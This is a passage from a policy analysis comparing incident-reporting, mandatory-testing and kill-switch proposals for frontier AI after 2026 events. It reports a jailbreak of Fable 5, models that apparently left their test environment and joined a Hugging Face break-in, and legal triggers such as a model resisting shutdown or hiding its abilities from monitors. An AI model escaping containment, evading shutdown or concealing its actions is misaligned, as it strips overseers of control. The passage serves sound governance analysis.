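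The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate with extensive access to the model, and then require every relevant developer to improve its security. Ortega borrows these elements from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens.

This definition of an incident is much better than California's for officials who want early warning. The jailbreak of June 2026 would have qualified at once, even if nobody had been hurt, because it weakened the claim that Fable 5's safeguards worked. But Ortega's regime covers only models that the public can already use. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, and neither was the one in the worked example. Ortega accepts that developers could in principle write such cases to cover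 internal use as well, and last summer's events make that look essential.

Whether a company meets a 24-hour deadline also depends on when the clock starts. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and announced it the next day. But if the clock had started when a team first saw the odd behaviour in late May, the company would have been almost eight weeks late. Anthropic identified its first three cases on Friday 24 July and told the affected organisations on Monday, so it would have missed a deadline that included the weekend.

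### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a proposal on 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department's letter. Qualified third parties would test frontier models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the others. According to The Decoder, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compared this to the inspections an aircraft must pass before it can fly. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", in a passage that Rozenshtein quotes.

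Amodei's plan would supply the missing domestic power, because an agency could withdraw a model for being dangerous without first having to find a foreign customer. The plan is less suited to a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. As a remedy, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, suggested in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) regularly assessing the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company plans to release them.

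Compulsory testing needs enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises another framework on this ground. That framework would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate each model before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed centre would not stop any release. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be quicker than a new industry of private ones.

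### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut their models down, and would let the homeland security secretary order them to do so. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems.

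The secretary, acting through CISA's director, would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction; a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system; loss of control; and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and could range from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records for investigators to study.

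A company that disobeyed would risk penalties of up to $20 million a day. Over 18 days the maximum would be $360 million, more than the $240 million that a model making $400 million a month in profit would earn in that time. A breach of the duty to maintain a shutdown capability would cost up to $2 million a day.

The bill would fill the domestic gap, because none of its triggers requires a foreign link. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised it for a similar reason, telling Roll Call that no current law guarantees that companies can shut down a malfunctioning system (*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). As written, however, the bill might not cover the incidents that prompted it, because covered incidents must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that its models were taking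 a test the whole time. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the models had left theirs. The government's reading is better, but a company facing $20 million a day would contest it.

The definition of a covered company also leaves gaps. A company must make "such technology" available to others and earn its $500 million from it. Read strictly, this leaves out an unreleased model that nobody outside the company uses or pays for, and a cloud company that only rented servers to a model using a false name. CISA could amend the definitions by rule, and would need to do so to cover these cases. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill also does not affect models whose weights are public.

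The bill would not have authorised the order of June 2026 either. The jailbreak let people misuse Fable 5, but no one had lost control of the model. The secretary also could not act on good evidence that an incident was about to happen, because the bill requires one to have already "occurred".

PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed the bill, H.R. 9917, as still in committee in late August. A less far-reaching draft in Congress, called the Great American AI Act, would require developers of leading models to disclose risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go further, permanently banning artificial superintelligence and creating a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.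 Sanders's bill would do little to address the first 72 hours of an emergency.

In the table below, a dash marks a point that summaries of the proposal leave open.

| | Ortega's incident regime | Amodei's proposal | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Event that weakens a claim in the developer's national security case | Third-party test that finds an unacceptable risk | Loss of control, interference with shutdown, concealment, or severe unintended harm |
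| Who decides | Government agency | Government agency | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Time limit | – | – | None |
| Review | – | Safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions | Reconsideration by the secretary, then the D.C. Circuit |
| Compensation | – | – | None |

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force during that time. The official who issued the order would therefore also decide whether to reconsider it, whereas an independent board reviews emergency suspensions in aviation. Orders would also have no expiry date, so one could remain in force after the reasons for it had passed, as the orders for the Campbell coal plant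 arguably did. It would be easy to add a 15-day limit like the one on emergency orders for attacks on the power grid.

### Objections to a new power

An official who can shut down a model used by hundreds of millions of people can also use the threat of a shutdown to retaliate against its developer. The government has said that it based the June order on its own assessment of the danger. But Rozenshtein recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was in a separate dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order and said it proved the Pentagon was right to have thrown the company out. His reaction is poor evidence of Commerce's motives, but it shows why a developer might doubt that the next order would be impartial. The Kill Switch Act's defined triggers and required report to Congress would make an unfair order easier to expose, but they would not stop an official from acting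 against one company while overlooking the same behaviour at another.

The rules themselves could also favour some companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Amodei of proposing strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance, since a large company can afford tests that would burden a small one. Revenue thresholds like those in Lieu's bill reduce this problem, but they also exempt a small developer with a dangerous model.

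The effect on candour is harder to fix. Anthropic searched for intrusions that the victims had not noticed and published what it found. A company might search less eagerly if each discovery could lead to a shutdown order. Arnold and Llerena observe that voluntary disclosure already exposes the more forthcoming companies to greater scrutiny. They recommend broad reporting duties that are confidential and undemanding, with onerous disclosures reserved for narrower categories of harm. Lieu's bill exempts companies' submissions from freedom of information laws. But the same agency would receive the reports and carry out the shutdowns, so a company's lawyers would check every draft report for anything that could prompt a shutdown order.

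Shutting down a model can do damage. In June the National Security Agency lost a model it was using, and a hospital that relied on one to read scans or manage drug orders could be worse off. Defenders need models too. Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack using open models that no developer could have switched off. Lieu's bill directs CISA to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules. The clause on emergency orders is looser, as it requires an order to be proportionate to the incident but does not mention the harm the order would do to people who depend on the model.
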